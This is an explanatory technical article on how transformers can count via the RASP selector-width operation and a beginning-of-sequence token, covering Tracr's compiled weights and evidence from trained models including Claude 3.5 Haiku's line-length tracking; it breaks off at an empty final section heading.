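# Selector width in RASP and Tracr: how a transformer can count by attending to a beginning-of-sequence token

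## What selector width computes, and why it needs a fixed token

Selector width is an operation in RASP, a small programming language whose instructions mirror the parts of a transformer. For each position in a sequence, it counts the positions that a given attention pattern selects. *Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) introduced RASP to make it easier to reason about what transformers can compute. This matters because nearly all current language models use transformers, which Jurafsky and Martin (2025) describe in *Speech and Language Processing* as the standard architecture for building such models.

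Counting is difficult for an attention head, the component that moves information between positions, because the head averages what it reads, and an average doesn't show how many items went into it. Selector width recovers that number by having the head also read one token that never changes, normally a beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token placed before the input. The more positions the head reads, the smaller the share of attention left on the BOS token, so the count can be calculated from that share.

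### The parts of a transformer

A transformer takes in a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words or single characters) and keeps one vector of numbers for each position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream. It starts as an encoding of the token, and each layer reads from it and adds its output to it. Attention layers, which contain one or more heads, alternate with MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers.

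A head computes three smaller vectors from the residual stream at each position: a query, a key and a value. To update position i, it multiplies the query at i with the key at every position j, which gives a score s(i,j) for each pair. A function called softmax then turns the scores into weights:

a(i,j) = exp(s(i,j)) / Σₖ exp(s(i,k))

The weights are positive and sum to one, so the head's output at i is an average of the values at all positions, weighted by a(i,j). If k positions share the same high score and the others score far lower, each of the k gets a weight very close to 1/k and the rest get almost no weight.

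Two features of this arrangement matter for counting. The weights always sum to one, however many positions share them, and the value at position j depends only on j, so it is the same for every position that attends to j. Elhage and colleagues make the related point that where a head reads from can be separated from what information it moves.

The MLP applies the same function to the vector at each position separately, so it moves no information between positions. With enough hidden units, it can approximate practically any function, including the reciprocal 1/x, which we will need below.

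### Select, aggregate and elementwise operations

A RASP program operates on sequences of the same length as its input. It starts with `tokens`, the input itself, and `indices`, the positions counted from 0. Elementwise operations such as `indices+1` act on each position separately and represent the MLP.

RASP represents attention as two operations, `select` and `aggregate`. `select` compares each key with each query under a condition and produces a selector, a table of true and false values with one row for each query. With keys [0,1,2], queries [1,2,3] and the condition "key less than query", the first row selects one position, the second selects two and the third selects all three. `aggregate` takes a selector and a sequence of values, and averages the selected values in each row. With this selector and the values [10,20,30], it returns [10,15,20]. If a row selects nothing, `aggregate`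 returns a default value for that row, usually 0.

A RASP selector deliberately simplifies attention scores, which vary continuously, to a yes or a no for each pair of positions. Weiss and colleagues explain that in a transformer, the selected pairs have similar high scores and the others have strongly negative ones, so softmax gives the selected positions equal weights. Programs can also combine selectors entry by entry with "and", "or" and "not".

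Selector width counts the true entries in each row of a selector. We write w for the count at a given position. The standard example is the selector `select(tokens,tokens,==)`, in which each position selects every position with the same token, including itself. Its width at each position is the number of times that position's token occurs in the input, which is the histogram task. For "hello", the widths are [1,1,2,2,1], because l occurs twice and every other letter occurs once.

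Selector width can also help sort a sequence. Suppose each position selects the letters that come before its own in the alphabet, plus any earlier copies of its own letter. For "hello", the widths are [1,0,2,3,4], which are the letters' positions in sorted order, counting from 0. A second attention step can then move the letters to those positions to give "ehllo". Weiss and colleagues call selector width powerful, but it doesn't extend what the language can express, since they build it entirely from `select`, `aggregate` and elementwise arithmetic.

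### Why an average hides the count

An attention head can't count the positions it selects simply by sending a 1 from each and collecting the ones. A row that selects w positions gives each of them weight 1/w, so the weighted ones add up to 1, whether w is 2 or 200. *Thinking Like Transformers* (2025), a set of slides for a practical session on RASP, deliberately has students make this mistake. Their first attempt at computing the length of the input selects every position, sends ones, and gets 1 regardless of length.

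The code from *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023) uses a variant of RASP called RASP-L, whose averaging function adds up the selected values in each row, then divides by the selector width. If all the values are ones, the sum is the width, and dividing it by itself gives 1, so the count is lost. An ordinary program can skip the division to keep the count, but a softmax head can't, because the division is part of how it makes its weights.

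Rush and Weiss present RASPy, a Python version of RASP, in a 2023 blog post also titled *Thinking Like Transformers*. Aggregation in RASPy sums instead of averaging, so a histogram takes one line of code and needs no fixed token. They note that, as a result, RASPy may underestimate by a factor of two the number of layers that a transformer built on averages would need.

### Making the average depend on the count

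The average has to vary with w. It does if exactly one of the w selected positions sends a 1 and the others send 0, because the average is then 1/w, and its reciprocal is the count. If every selected position sent a 1, the average would be 1 for any w.

Every reader must select the sender exactly once. In the histogram task, the two a's in "aba" select positions 0 and 2 while the b selects only position 1, so no single position can be the sender for all three. Sending a 1 from "the token being counted" doesn't work either, because readers count different tokens and a sender gives every reader the same value. The practical-session slides mention using the first occurrence of each token as the sender, but finding first occurrences requires another attention step in an earlier layer. This method also requires all readers of the same token to select the same set of positions, which they do in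 the histogram task, but an arbitrary selector may give every reader a different set.

Weiss and colleagues' solution is to stop looking for a sender inside the selected set and add one from outside. Put a BOS token, written §, at the front of the input. Let it send 1 and let every other position send 0. Then widen the selector so that every row includes §, whatever else it picks. A reader with w ordinary positions in its row now reads w + 1 positions, each with weight 1/(1+w), and only one of them contributes anything:

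x = 1 × 1/(1+w) + w × 0 × 1/(1+w) = 1/(1+w)

The head's output x is the weight on the BOS token. Solving for w gives

w = 1/x − 1

which involves a single number at a single position and is therefore a job for the MLP. Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, use the same two formulas in their compiler, which turns RASP programs into the weights of a working transformer.

In slides for a talk on the paper, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav run the method on "§hello". At either l, the head attends to § and the two l's, each with weight 1/3. Only § has the value 1, and the l's have the value 0, so x = 1/3 and w = 1/x − 1 = 2. The results for the whole sequence follow.

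| Reading position | Positions read | BOS weight x | w = 1/x − 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| § | § | 1 | 0 |
| h | §, h | 1/2 | 1 |
| e | §, e | 1/2 | 1 |
| l | §, l, l | 1/3 | 2 |
| l | §, l, l | 1/3 | 2 |
| o | §, o | 1/2 | 1 |

In the first row, § matches itself, but by convention the count excludes it, so its width is 0. The formula also works for a row that selects nothing, because the head then attends only to §, which makes x equal to 1 and w equal to 0. Without the extra token, the head would have nothing to average in such a row.

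### The program, with and without a BOS token

The RASP code for selector width, in the appendix of the 2021 paper, takes a selector `sel` and a flag, `assume_bos`, indicating whether the input starts with a BOS token. One function covers both cases because it always treats position 0 as the fixed sender. That position holds § if there is a BOS token; otherwise it holds an ordinary part of the input, and the program has to correct the result afterwards.

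The first line defines `light0`, the sequence of values to send, which has a 1 at position 0 and 0 everywhere else. The next two lines build two selectors from `sel`. In `or0`, each row selects position 0 and everything `sel` selects. In `and0`, each row selects position 0 if `sel` selects it, and otherwise nothing.

`or0_0_frac` aggregates `light0` through `or0` to get x in the derivation, the share of attention on position 0. `or0_width` is its reciprocal, the number of positions in the widened row. `and0_width` aggregates `light0` through `and0` with a default of 0, so it equals 1 where `sel` selected position 0 and 0 elsewhere.

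The code then computes two results. `bos_res` is `or0_width` minus 1, which removes position 0 from the count. This is the answer if position 0 holds a BOS token, which, according to a comment in the code, isn't counted even when `sel` selects it. `nobos_res` is `bos_res` plus `and0_width`, which adds position 0 back for the rows where `sel` selected it. The last line returns one of the two results, depending on the flag.

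The input "aba", with no BOS token and the same-token selector, shows why the repair is necessary. The correct answer is [2,1,2].

| Quantity | a (position 0) | b (position 1) | a (position 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value sent (`light0`) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Positions in `sel` | 0, 2 | 1 | 0, 2 |
| Positions in `or0` | 0, 2 | 0, 1 | 0, 2 |
| `or0_0_frac` | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| `or0_width` | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| `bos_res` | 1 | 1 | 1 |
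| Positions in `and0` | 0 | none | 0 |
| `and0_width` | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| `nobos_res` | 2 | 1 | 2 |

The first measurement, the share of attention on position 0, is 1/2 at all three positions. Each a attends to two positions because there are two a's. The b also attends to two, but one of them is position 0, which the program added. The program has to use `and0` to determine whether the original selector included position 0.

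The version without a BOS token needs a second head because a head has only one set of weights per reading position, and `or0` and `and0` require different weights. At position 2, for example, `or0` splits attention evenly between positions 0 and 2, while `and0` puts all of it on position 0. Neither head needs the other's output, so both fit in the same layer. With a BOS token, the program never uses `and0`, so one head is enough. Weiss and colleagues describe § as a "neutral" position that provides a fixed signal. Without one, the transformer has to treat some agreed position as neutral in one head and account for it separately in another.

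The practical-session slides derive the same program from a simpler one for histograms. In the histogram program, the second head fetches the token at position 0, and an elementwise comparison checks whether it matches the token at the current position. To handle any selector, the slides replace this comparison with a check of whether the selector selects position 0.

This general construction uses two heads. A RASP program gives an upper bound on the number of heads a task needs, and some tasks can be done with fewer. For a histogram over a small alphabet, one head would be enough if the `or0` head also sent an indicator for each letter alongside `light0`. At the b in "aba", half of what the head reads would be an a, which shows that position 0 was included only because the construction forces it. At either a, the head would read only a's, so position 0 belongs in the row. This version puts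 more numbers in the residual stream, and it works only when the letters show which positions belong in the row, which not every selector guarantees.

A real head can't directly reproduce the table's result at position 1. There, `and0` selects nothing and RASP supplies the default 0, but softmax weights must sum to one. If all scores were equally low, attention would spread evenly over the three positions and the result would be 1/3. In slides for a later talk, Weiss and colleagues leave as a discussion question how a transformer could aggregate over no positions. Lindner and colleagues made the BOS token compulsory in Tracr partly because of this problem.

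### Length and running counts

RASP's built-in `length` uses the same reciprocal in its simplest form. Every position selects every position, position 0 sends a 1 while the others send 0, and the program inverts the average. On "hello", the average is 0.2 at every position, so the result is 5. The program doesn't need to add position 0 to the selector or correct the count afterward, because every row already includes position 0 and it should be counted.

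Lindner and colleagues note that `length` needs attention to future tokens, so it stops working when a head can only look backwards, as in most language models that generate text. It then computes the number of positions so far, which on "hello" is [1,2,3,4,5]. Selector width with a BOS token is less affected. It counts only the selected positions up to the current one, but every later position can still attend to § because it comes first.

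Each position can also compute the number of positions so far without attention, as `indices+1`. The function `num_prevs` uses this to count how many positions, up to and including the current one, have some property, such as holding an opening parenthesis. It selects all positions up to the current one, averages a value that is 1 where the property holds and 0 elsewhere, and multiplies the average by `indices+1`. At the last position of "(()", the average is 2/3, and 2/3 × 3 gives two opening parentheses. The 1s now come from the positions being counted. That failed before only because the number of positions read was unknown, and here it is `indices+1`. Counting the a's in a whole input works the same way, with `length` in place of `indices+1`.

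`num_prevs` applies in fewer cases than selector width because it can only count by a property that depends on the sender alone, such as being an opening parenthesis. It can't count the senders that hold the same token as the reader, because that property depends on the reader too. The paper's program for checking nested parentheses of several types needs both methods. It uses `num_prevs` to find each parenthesis's nesting depth, then uses selector width to count, for each one, the parentheses up to that point at the same depth.

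## How Tracr turns selector width into weights

Tracr calculates a transformer's weights directly from a RASP program, without any training.

Lindner and colleagues built Tracr mainly to test interpretability tools, which are meant to explain how a neural network produces its outputs. Researchers usually don't know what algorithm a trained network has learned, so it's hard for them to tell whether a tool's explanation is right. For a compiled network, they can check the explanation against the RASP program. Lindner and colleagues report that other researchers have since used Tracr to check a method that automatically finds the parts of a transformer responsible for a behavior. They regard passing such tests as a minimum requirement, because compiled models are simpler and tidier than trained ones.

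The compiler first converts the program into a graph with one node per operation and works out which values each operation can produce. It can list them all because the user sets the vocabulary and the maximum input length in advance. It then translates each operation into an attention head or an MLP, arranges these in layers and writes out the weight matrices. Each operation's result gets its own coordinates in the residual stream. A numerical result uses one coordinate, which holds the value. A one-hot result uses one coordinate for each possible value, with a 1 for the current value and 0 for the others.

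Tracr compiles selector width into one attention head followed by one MLP. Weiss and colleagues had already written selector width in plain RASP, but Lindner and colleagues made it a built-in operation because the most efficient version uses the BOS token, which Tracr adds automatically and hides from the RASP program.

### The attention head

The head relies on two special coordinates. One, called `one`, holds a 1 at every position. The other, `tokens:bos`, holds a 1 at the BOS position and 0 everywhere else. The score between a reading position i and another position j is

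s(i,j) = rᵢᵀ W rⱼ, with W = 100 × (S + β · u_one u_bosᵀ)

where rᵢ and rⱼ are the residual stream vectors at the two positions, and u_one and u_bos are unit vectors along the special coordinates.

The matrix S encodes the selector. It has a row for each value the reader can hold and a column for each value the other position can hold, with a 1 wherever the selector's condition is true. For the same-token selector, S is the identity matrix, because each token matches only itself. Multiplying S by two one-hot vectors picks out a single entry, so Tracr's heads accept only one-hot queries and keys.

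The second term is a matrix with a single nonzero entry, β, in the row for `one` and the column for `tokens:bos`. Every query position has a 1 in `one`, and only the BOS position has a 1 in `tokens:bos`, so the term adds β to every query position's score for BOS and leaves all other scores unchanged.

For selector width, β is 1. After multiplication by 100, BOS and the selected positions all score 100, and the unselected positions score 0. If w of the n ordinary positions are selected, softmax gives BOS the weight

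x = 1 / (1 + w + (n − w)e⁻¹⁰⁰)

Since e⁻¹⁰⁰ is about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴, this is effectively 1/(1+w). Without the factor of 100, an unselected position would get e⁻¹, or 37%, of the weight of a selected one, and the count would be wrong. The head copies `tokens:bos` from the positions it attends to into a new coordinate, which therefore holds x.

Ordinary `aggregate` operations use the same construction with β equal to 1/2, so BOS scores 50. If the selector picks at least one position, each selected position scores 100 and BOS gets almost no weight. If it picks none, every position except BOS scores 0 and BOS gets almost all the weight. The head then outputs the default value that RASP requires for an empty row.

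| Operation | β | BOS score | BOS weight, nothing selected | BOS weight, two positions selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selector width | 1 | 100 | 1 | 1/3 |
| Ordinary `aggregate` | 1/2 | 50 | 1 | about 10⁻²² |

### Why Tracr can't compile the 2021 program directly

The 2021 program builds `or0` by using "or" to add position 0 to the selector it counts. Tracr doesn't allow this because an attention head has only one score matrix, and combining two selectors in it can be difficult or impossible.

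Combining selectors with "and" is easier. If the head adds the score matrices of two selectors, a position scores 2 when both select it and at most 1 otherwise. After scaling, these become 200 and at most 100, so softmax gives practically all the weight to the positions that both selectors pick. The BOS coefficient must also rise, to 3/2 if BOS is only a default or to 2 if the head should always read it. An early draft of the Tracr paper argued that a single head couldn't do this efficiently, but the argument left out the effect of softmax on the scores. Lindner and colleagues credit Gurkenglas, a user of the online forum LessWrong, with pointing out the mistake.

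Adding scores doesn't work for "or", because a position that both selectors pick scores 2 and a position that only one picks scores 1. The two should get equal attention, but after scaling, the position that scores 2 gets nearly all of it. Lindner and colleagues prove in Lemma F.1 that, in general, no other score matrix solves the problem when the two selectors use separate variables.

Suppose every token has a letter and a color, and a head should select positions that share the reader's letter or color. For a given reader, a position's score is the sum of a contribution from its letter and one from its color. If the reader is a red *a*, it must select both a red *a* and a red *b*, since both match its color. These two positions need equal scores, so the letters *a* and *b* must contribute equally. But then a blue *a* and a blue *b* also get equal scores, although the reader should select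 only the blue *a*.

The lemma extends this argument to other pairs of selectors, with two narrow exceptions. The first is when at least one of the selectors is constant. The second is when each selector's condition splits into a test on the reader and a separate test on the position it reads. "Same letter" doesn't split this way, because the matching letter depends on the reader.

If both selectors compare the same two variables, the programmer can get around the lemma by writing a single condition that contains the "or". Otherwise, an earlier MLP can merge the letter and color into one variable with a value for every pair. With ten letters and ten colors, that variable needs 100 coordinates instead of 20. Lindner and colleagues left this merging step out of the compiler, partly because it makes the model larger and partly because each selector in the program would no longer correspond to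 a single attention head.

Selector width avoids the obstacle because it needs only "selected, or BOS", and those two conditions never hold at the same position. The BOS position contains no ordinary token or index, so S always gives it a score of 0. The rank-one term gives every other position a score of 0. The sum of the two scores is therefore always 0 or 1, which is the "or" that the program needs. The lemma doesn't rule this out because its proof requires that any value of one variable can occur with any value of the other.

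The same addition would fail without a BOS token. In "aba", the second "a" selects position 0 because the letter there is also "a", and `or0` then adds position 0 again. Position 0 would score 200 and the second "a" 100, so position 0 would take all the attention. The head would output x = 1 instead of 1/2, and even after the correction for position 0, the program would count one "a" instead of two.

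### The MLP as a lookup table

The MLP has to turn x into w = 1/x − 1 for only a finite set of inputs. If the maximum input length is N, the width is a whole number from 0 to N, so x can only be 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on down to 1/(N+1). The compiler lists these inputs, applies round(1/x − 1) to each and builds an MLP that maps each input to its result. It does the division and rounding while building the model, so neither operation appears in the finished network.

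According to Lindner and colleagues, the first layer of such an MLP sorts the input into buckets around the known values, and the second layer assigns an output to each bucket. This is possible because two ReLU units (hidden units that turn negative numbers into 0 and leave positive numbers unchanged) can make a step:

ReLU(L(x − t) + 1) − ReLU(L(x − t))

This expression is 0 when x is below t − 1/L and 1 when x is at least t, and it rises steeply in between if L is large. For N = 3, the possible inputs are 1/4, 1/3, 1/2 and 1, which stand for widths 3, 2, 1 and 0. Three steps, one in each gap, can separate them. For a numerical output, the second layer can start at 3 and subtract 1 for each step that x has passed. For a one-hot output, each step can move the 1 from one coordinate to the next. The gaps narrow from 1/2 between widths 0 and 1 to 1/30 between widths 4 and 5, so larger counts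 need sharper steps.

The rounding corrects small errors in computer arithmetic. Mathematically, 1/x − 1 is a whole number for every x on the list, but a computer stores most fractions only approximately. In standard 64-bit arithmetic, the first error occurs at 1/(1/49) − 1, which comes out as 48.00000000000001 instead of 48. Without rounding, this result would match no coordinate of a one-hot output, which has one coordinate for each allowed count.

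One of Tracr's automated tests guards against this error. It builds the block for sequences of 20 and 50 tokens, and fails if the calculated outputs don't match the expected ones. Only the 50-token case is long enough to include the problem at 48. The test never runs these blocks on an input, so it checks that the compiler can construct the table but not that the resulting weights count correctly to 50. The block's other tests run it on sequences of up to five tokens, and check that it outputs the length when the selector picks everything and 0 when it picks nothing.

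The MLP also has an extra hidden unit that removes unwanted values from the BOS position. At that position, the head attends only to BOS itself, so it writes x = 1, and the lookup table returns a width of 0, encoded as a 1 in the one-hot coordinate for zero. Tracr's other components require the BOS position to hold nothing except its two special coordinates. The extra unit is active only where `tokens:bos` is 1, and it subtracts both the x value and the one-hot value there.

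### Sorting three numbers

A program that sorts numbers without duplicates shows the whole block at work. As with the letters of "hello", each item's width gives its place in the sorted sequence, and a second head moves it there. For the input BOS, 3, 1, 2, the first head has these scores:

| Reader | BOS | 3 | 1 | 2 | BOS weight x | Width w |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 1/3 | 2 |
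| 1 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 1/2 | 1 |

The MLP turns the weights 1/3, 1 and 1/2 into the widths 2, 0 and 1. It has to output them in one-hot form because the second head uses them as keys. With a maximum length of 3, the compiler reserves four coordinates, for widths 0 to 3, because it uses a simple rule that covers every possible selector. This program never uses the coordinate for width 3, since no number in a sequence of three can have three smaller ones.

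In the second head, each position attends to the number whose selector width equals that position's index. The position at index 0 attends to the 1, the one at index 1 to the 2, and the one at index 2 to the 3, so the output is 1, 2, 3. This is an ordinary `aggregate`, with a BOS coefficient of 1/2.

If the first block had left a width of 0 at the BOS position, the query at index 0 would have matched both BOS and the number 1. BOS would have scored 150 (100 for the match plus its usual 50 as the default), and the number 1 would have scored 100. The output would then have started with the default value instead of the smallest number.

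The comparison has to be strictly "less than". The program printed in the Tracr paper uses "less than or equal", although the text next to it describes counting smaller elements. With "less than or equal", each number would also count itself, giving widths of 3, 1 and 2. No width would match index 0 and the 3 would be left out, so the output would be the default value followed by 1 and 2. The program library that DeepMind distributes with Tracr uses the strict comparison.

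Duplicates need an extra step because equal numbers have equal widths. In the input 2, 4, 1, 2, both 2s would have a width of 1 and no number would have a width of 2. Weiss and colleagues break such ties by position, using a combination of selectors that Tracr can't compile. The sorting program in DeepMind's library instead adds a small multiple of the index to each number before comparing them. With a maximum length of 5 and a smallest number of 1, the four numbers become 2, 4.2, 1.4 and 2.6. Their widths are 1, 3, 0 and 2, so each number has a different position in the sorted output.

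### What causal masking changes

Tracr normally compiles models in which every position can attend to every other. If the user sets a flag, it compiles attention heads with causal masking, which prevents a position from attending to later ones. Most of the compilation process stays the same.

With causal masking, the selector width block still works, but each position counts only the selected positions up to and including itself, so a program that needs the full count can fail. DeepMind's library lists its programs for length, histograms and sorting as working only without causal masking. In "abac", the first a can't attend to the second, so the histogram changes from [2,1,2,1] to [1,1,2,1].

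Sorting fails at both heads. On BOS, 3, 1, 2, the first head can no longer attend from the 3 to the smaller numbers after it, so the widths become 0, 0 and 1. The second head can't fetch numbers from later positions either. At index 0, the only number it can attend to is the 3, whose width is now 0, so it outputs 3. At indices 1 and 2, no position it can attend to has the matching width, so it returns the default value.

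## Whether trained transformers count this way

The 2021 program and Tracr show that a transformer can have weights that implement counting by attending to the BOS token. They don't show that training produces such weights, since training normally rewards only correct outputs and there are other ways to count. The evidence that trained transformers count this way is fairly good for small ones trained to count, and much weaker for language models.

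### The 2021 experiments

Weiss and colleagues ran the first test in *Thinking Like Transformers*. They trained small transformers to compute histograms of random strings of 0 to 100 letters, drawn from a 26-letter alphabet. They trained each model on 50,000 strings and tested it on another 1,000. For each task, they trained four models with different learning-rate settings.

| Input | Heads (one layer) | Best accuracy | Average accuracy | Attention matches the program |
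|---|---|---|---|---|
| With BOS | 1 | 100% | not reported | yes |
| Without BOS | 2 | 99.97% | 99.9% | no |
| Without BOS | 1 | not reported | 91.9% | not reported |

The first row is the paper's main evidence for selector width in a trained model. The head learned to attend to § and to copies of the current letter, although the training did not supervise where it attended.

However, the comparison was visual, and the input in the published example, "§aabbaabb", has four a's and four b's. The program would put a weight of 1/5 on § at every letter, so the picture doesn't show whether the BOS weight changes with the count. The paper also reports no test of whether the MLP used that weight. The counts were mostly small, too. Even in a string of 100 random letters, the letter at a given position occurs about five times on average.

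Without BOS, the two-head models were nearly perfect, but their attention didn't match the program. They presumably counted in some other way.

A separate experiment used the double-histogram task, which asks how many distinct tokens occur as often as the current one. The RASP program for it uses selector width twice. Weiss and colleagues trained a transformer with two layers of two heads each to reproduce both the correct outputs and the program's attention patterns. It reached 99.9% accuracy and its attention closely matched the program's, which shows that a transformer can learn the program when training specifies where to attend. The best model of the same size trained on outputs alone reached 99.58% accuracy, but its attention didn't match the program's.

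Sorting is a clearer case where training found a different method. The RASP program needs two layers, but one-layer models averaged 99.0% accuracy, and 99.9% with twice as many heads. Their attention was fairly uniform over the input. Weiss and colleagues think these models used the limited alphabet to do a bucket sort, in which each position computes how often every symbol occurs and uses those counts to determine which symbol belongs there.

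### Comparing tokens or keeping an inventory

In *Counting in Small Transformers*, Behrens, Biggio and Zdeborová (2024) looked more closely at what such models learn by training one-layer, one-head transformers on histograms of ten tokens drawn from 32 symbols. They varied the size of the residual stream and the number of hidden neurons in the MLP, with five runs for each combination, and compared the trained models with their own hand-constructed solutions.

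With BOS and softmax, their construction needs only one hidden neuron. The BOS embedding is the sum of all the symbols' embeddings, so every symbol matches BOS exactly as well as it matches itself. If the current symbol occurs w times among the ten tokens, the BOS weight is

x = e / ((w + 1)e + 10 − w)

which is about 0.188 for one occurrence and 0.128 for five. Unlike in Tracr, the other symbols keep a noticeable share of the attention, so 1/x − 1 would give the wrong answer. This does no harm here because the length is always ten. Each count has its own BOS weight, and the output layer only has to tell ten values apart. Behrens and colleagues call this relation-based counting, because attention does the work of comparing tokens with each other.

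Without BOS, a single neuron can't recover the count from the average. The construction for this case therefore uses what Behrens and colleagues call an inventory, with one hidden neuron for each symbol. The neuron for "a" takes the share of attention on a's, adds 1 if the current token is "a", and subtracts 1. At any other token the result is zero or negative, so the neuron stays off. At an "a" the result is the share of attention on a's, from which the output layer can determine the count.

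The inventory depends on the fixed length, because an average only gives proportions. An "a" puts the same share of its attention on a's in "ab" as in "aabb", although the counts are 1 and 2. Weiss and colleagues varied the length, so their one-head models without BOS couldn't rely on shares alone. This may partly explain why those models averaged 91.9%.

The one-neuron solution needs BOS because of softmax. If the attention weights don't have to sum to one, their total can grow with the count, and Behrens and colleagues construct a solution with one neuron and no BOS. With one hidden neuron and a residual stream of at least 32 dimensions, their trained models without softmax or BOS performed about as well as those with BOS.

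Training mostly followed these predictions:

| Trained model (softmax, 32 symbols, length 10) | Residual stream size | Hidden neurons | Accuracy | What determined the predicted count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With BOS | 45 | 2 | 99.9% | the BOS weight |
| Without BOS | 32 | 32 | 99.47% | mainly the share of attention on the current symbol |

Behrens and colleagues fed the MLP artificial mixtures of embeddings to find out what it was using. In the model with BOS, the predicted count changed when they varied the BOS share, largely regardless of which other symbols were in the mixture. This is better evidence than the 2021 heatmap because it covers both halves of the method, in which the attention head encodes the count in the BOS weight and the MLP decodes it.

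The trained model counted through BOS, but apparently with the RASP selector reversed. Apart from BOS, its head attended less to copies of the current symbol than to other symbols. At a fixed sequence length, the BOS weight should therefore rise with the count, because each extra copy replaces a token that would have received more attention.

The result for a narrow MLP may not carry over to a wide one. With BOS and at least 32 hidden neurons, a model has room for both methods. Behrens and colleagues looked for traces of each in the weights of such models but couldn't determine whether the models used one method or a mixture. The 2021 models had 512 hidden units for 26 letters, so they had room for an inventory too. The experiments also left out causal masking and positional information, which language models generally have.

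### Training with part of the program in place

Researchers can also write part of a counting program and have the model learn the rest through training. Lindner and colleagues cite Friedman and colleagues (2023), who built on Tracr but learned programs from data instead of writing them by hand, by training restricted transformers that can then be converted into Python code.

Some heads in these models are numerical attention heads, which sum the selected values instead of averaging them and so can output the selector width directly. The model then only has to learn the selector. In one double-histogram model, a numerical head learned to select tokens equal to the current one, and an MLP learned to separate counts of 0 or 1 from larger counts.

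With eight symbols and at most eight tokens, the best models with numerical heads and variables reached 100% accuracy on histograms and 99.92% on double histograms. Without them, the best models reached 83.20% and 52.51%. Trained models evidently make good use of a built-in counting operation. But these models didn't have to learn the BOS method, because a numerical head does in one step what a standard transformer would need a BOS token and an MLP to do.

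Lindner and colleagues started their own experiment from a complete program. Tracr gives every variable separate coordinates, which makes its models larger than necessary. To compress these models, the researchers trained one matrix that maps the residual stream into fewer dimensions, and froze all the other weights. The training penalized both wrong outputs and differences from the original model's activations at each layer.

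The compressed version of the sorting model was almost perfectly accurate, but the average cosine similarity between its layer outputs and the original's stayed around 0.8, where 1 would mean they pointed in the same direction. Lindner and colleagues traced the difference to the selector width, which gives each number's target position. The original model stores it in one-hot form, while the compressed model appeared to store it as a single number. Because the attention and MLP weights were frozen, the experiment did not test whether training would discover selector width. It does show that a model can end up storing the count differently even when it starts with the right algorithm and is penalized for departing from it.

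### What attention to a separator token means

Heads in language models often put much of their attention on a token with little content of its own, such as BOS or a separator between sentences. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. In 2019, Clark and colleagues found many heads that do this in BERT, an early Google language model, and speculated that attending to a separator was a "no-op", a way for a head to do nothing when no other token is useful to it.

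Weiss and colleagues suggested that separators might also help with counting, since a fixed signal from a neutral position weakens as a head attends to more positions. They didn't test this on a language model.

In Tracr, the BOS token either acts as a default or helps to count, depending on its score. A trained head could score BOS anywhere between those two settings, so an attention sink may carry some information about a count even if no later layer uses it.

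High attention to BOS is therefore weak evidence for either explanation. Better evidence for selector width would be that the BOS weight changes because more positions share the attention, and that changing this weight experimentally changes the model's count.

*Bau Lab May Mech Interp Puzzle*, a blog post, analyzes a small trained transformer that counts the distinct symbols in a sequence of ten tokens. The model has 9,600 parameters, two attention layers and no MLPs, and it is right on every test example. It counts four of the ten symbols partly through BOS. One head in the second layer attends less to BOS when more of these four symbols are present. Since BOS pushes the prediction towards low counts, each one present raises the prediction by about one.

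This resembles selector width, but attention to BOS falls for a different reason. Heads in the first layer copy information about the four symbols to the position where the model gives its answer. That information cancels part of the query that makes the second-layer head attend to BOS, so the BOS score drops from 19.2 with none of the symbols present to 3.6 with all four. In selector width, the BOS score stays the same, and BOS gets a smaller share of the attention because other positions score equally high. This model also has no MLP, so it has no separate step for converting a BOS weight into a count.

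### How Claude 3.5 Haiku tracks the length of a line

The most detailed evidence from a full-size language model concerns line breaks. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts where lines end in fixed-width text. The model has to track how many characters have appeared since the last newline, estimate how many more will fit, and compare that number with the length of the next word. The researchers tested it on prose they had rewrapped to widths from 15 to 150 characters.

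The last newline acts as an attention sink for the counting heads, and attention to it falls as the line grows, but not as 1/(1+w). If a selector-width head selected every token since the newline, the newline's weight would be 1/2 after one token and 1/5 after four. One of Haiku's heads instead keeps its attention on the newline for about four tokens, then spreads it over the previous four to eight tokens. While the head attends to the newline, its output indicates a count of about 5 to 20 characters. Afterward, its output indicates about 40, with a correction for whether the tokens it reads are long or short.

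Other heads move their attention away from the newline at different points, and the model adds their outputs. Gurnee and colleagues could predict the character count with an R² of 0.93 (1 would be perfect) using five heads in the first layer, and 0.97 using eleven heads across the first two layers. The attention heads affected the count about four times as much as the MLPs did, whereas selector width needs an MLP to produce a count.

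A later version of the study, *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026), includes a simplified model of how one attention head could count characters. Each token since the newline gets a fixed attention weight α, and the newline gets the remainder, which is 1 − αj after j tokens. The newline has a value of 0, and every other token's value is its length in characters. With α = 0.1 and tokens of 4, 5 and 3 characters, the newline gets 0.7 of the attention and the head outputs 0.1 × (4 + 5 + 3) = 1.2, a tenth of the character count.

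This head needs no reciprocal, because as the line grows, the newline's weight falls while the weight on every other token stays the same. But softmax can produce these weights only if the newline's score also falls relative to the other tokens' scores, so the head already needs some information about position. The newline also has no attention left after 1/α tokens, or ten in this example. Haiku's heads are less regular, but their attention also shifts from the newline to later tokens as the line grows.

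Haiku represents the count as a point on a curve in a space of about six dimensions, with nearby counts at nearby points, rather than as a single number or in one-hot form. Gurnee and colleagues argue that this is a compromise, because a single coordinate would either need very large values or leave neighboring counts too close together, and a separate coordinate for each of 150 counts would use too many dimensions.

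Their interventions show that the model uses this representation. Replacing the vector for one count with the vector for another changed whether Haiku predicted a line break, and removing the six-dimensional space mainly hurt predictions of newlines. They also inserted the characters "@@", which mark the start of a section in some code listings. Heads that normally attend from one newline to the previous one then attended to "@@" as well, and the newline prediction became less likely. Haiku therefore uses a delimiter as a reference point for measuring length, which is consistent with Weiss and colleagues' suggestion, but it doesn't calculate the length the way selector width does.

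### Other evidence from 2026

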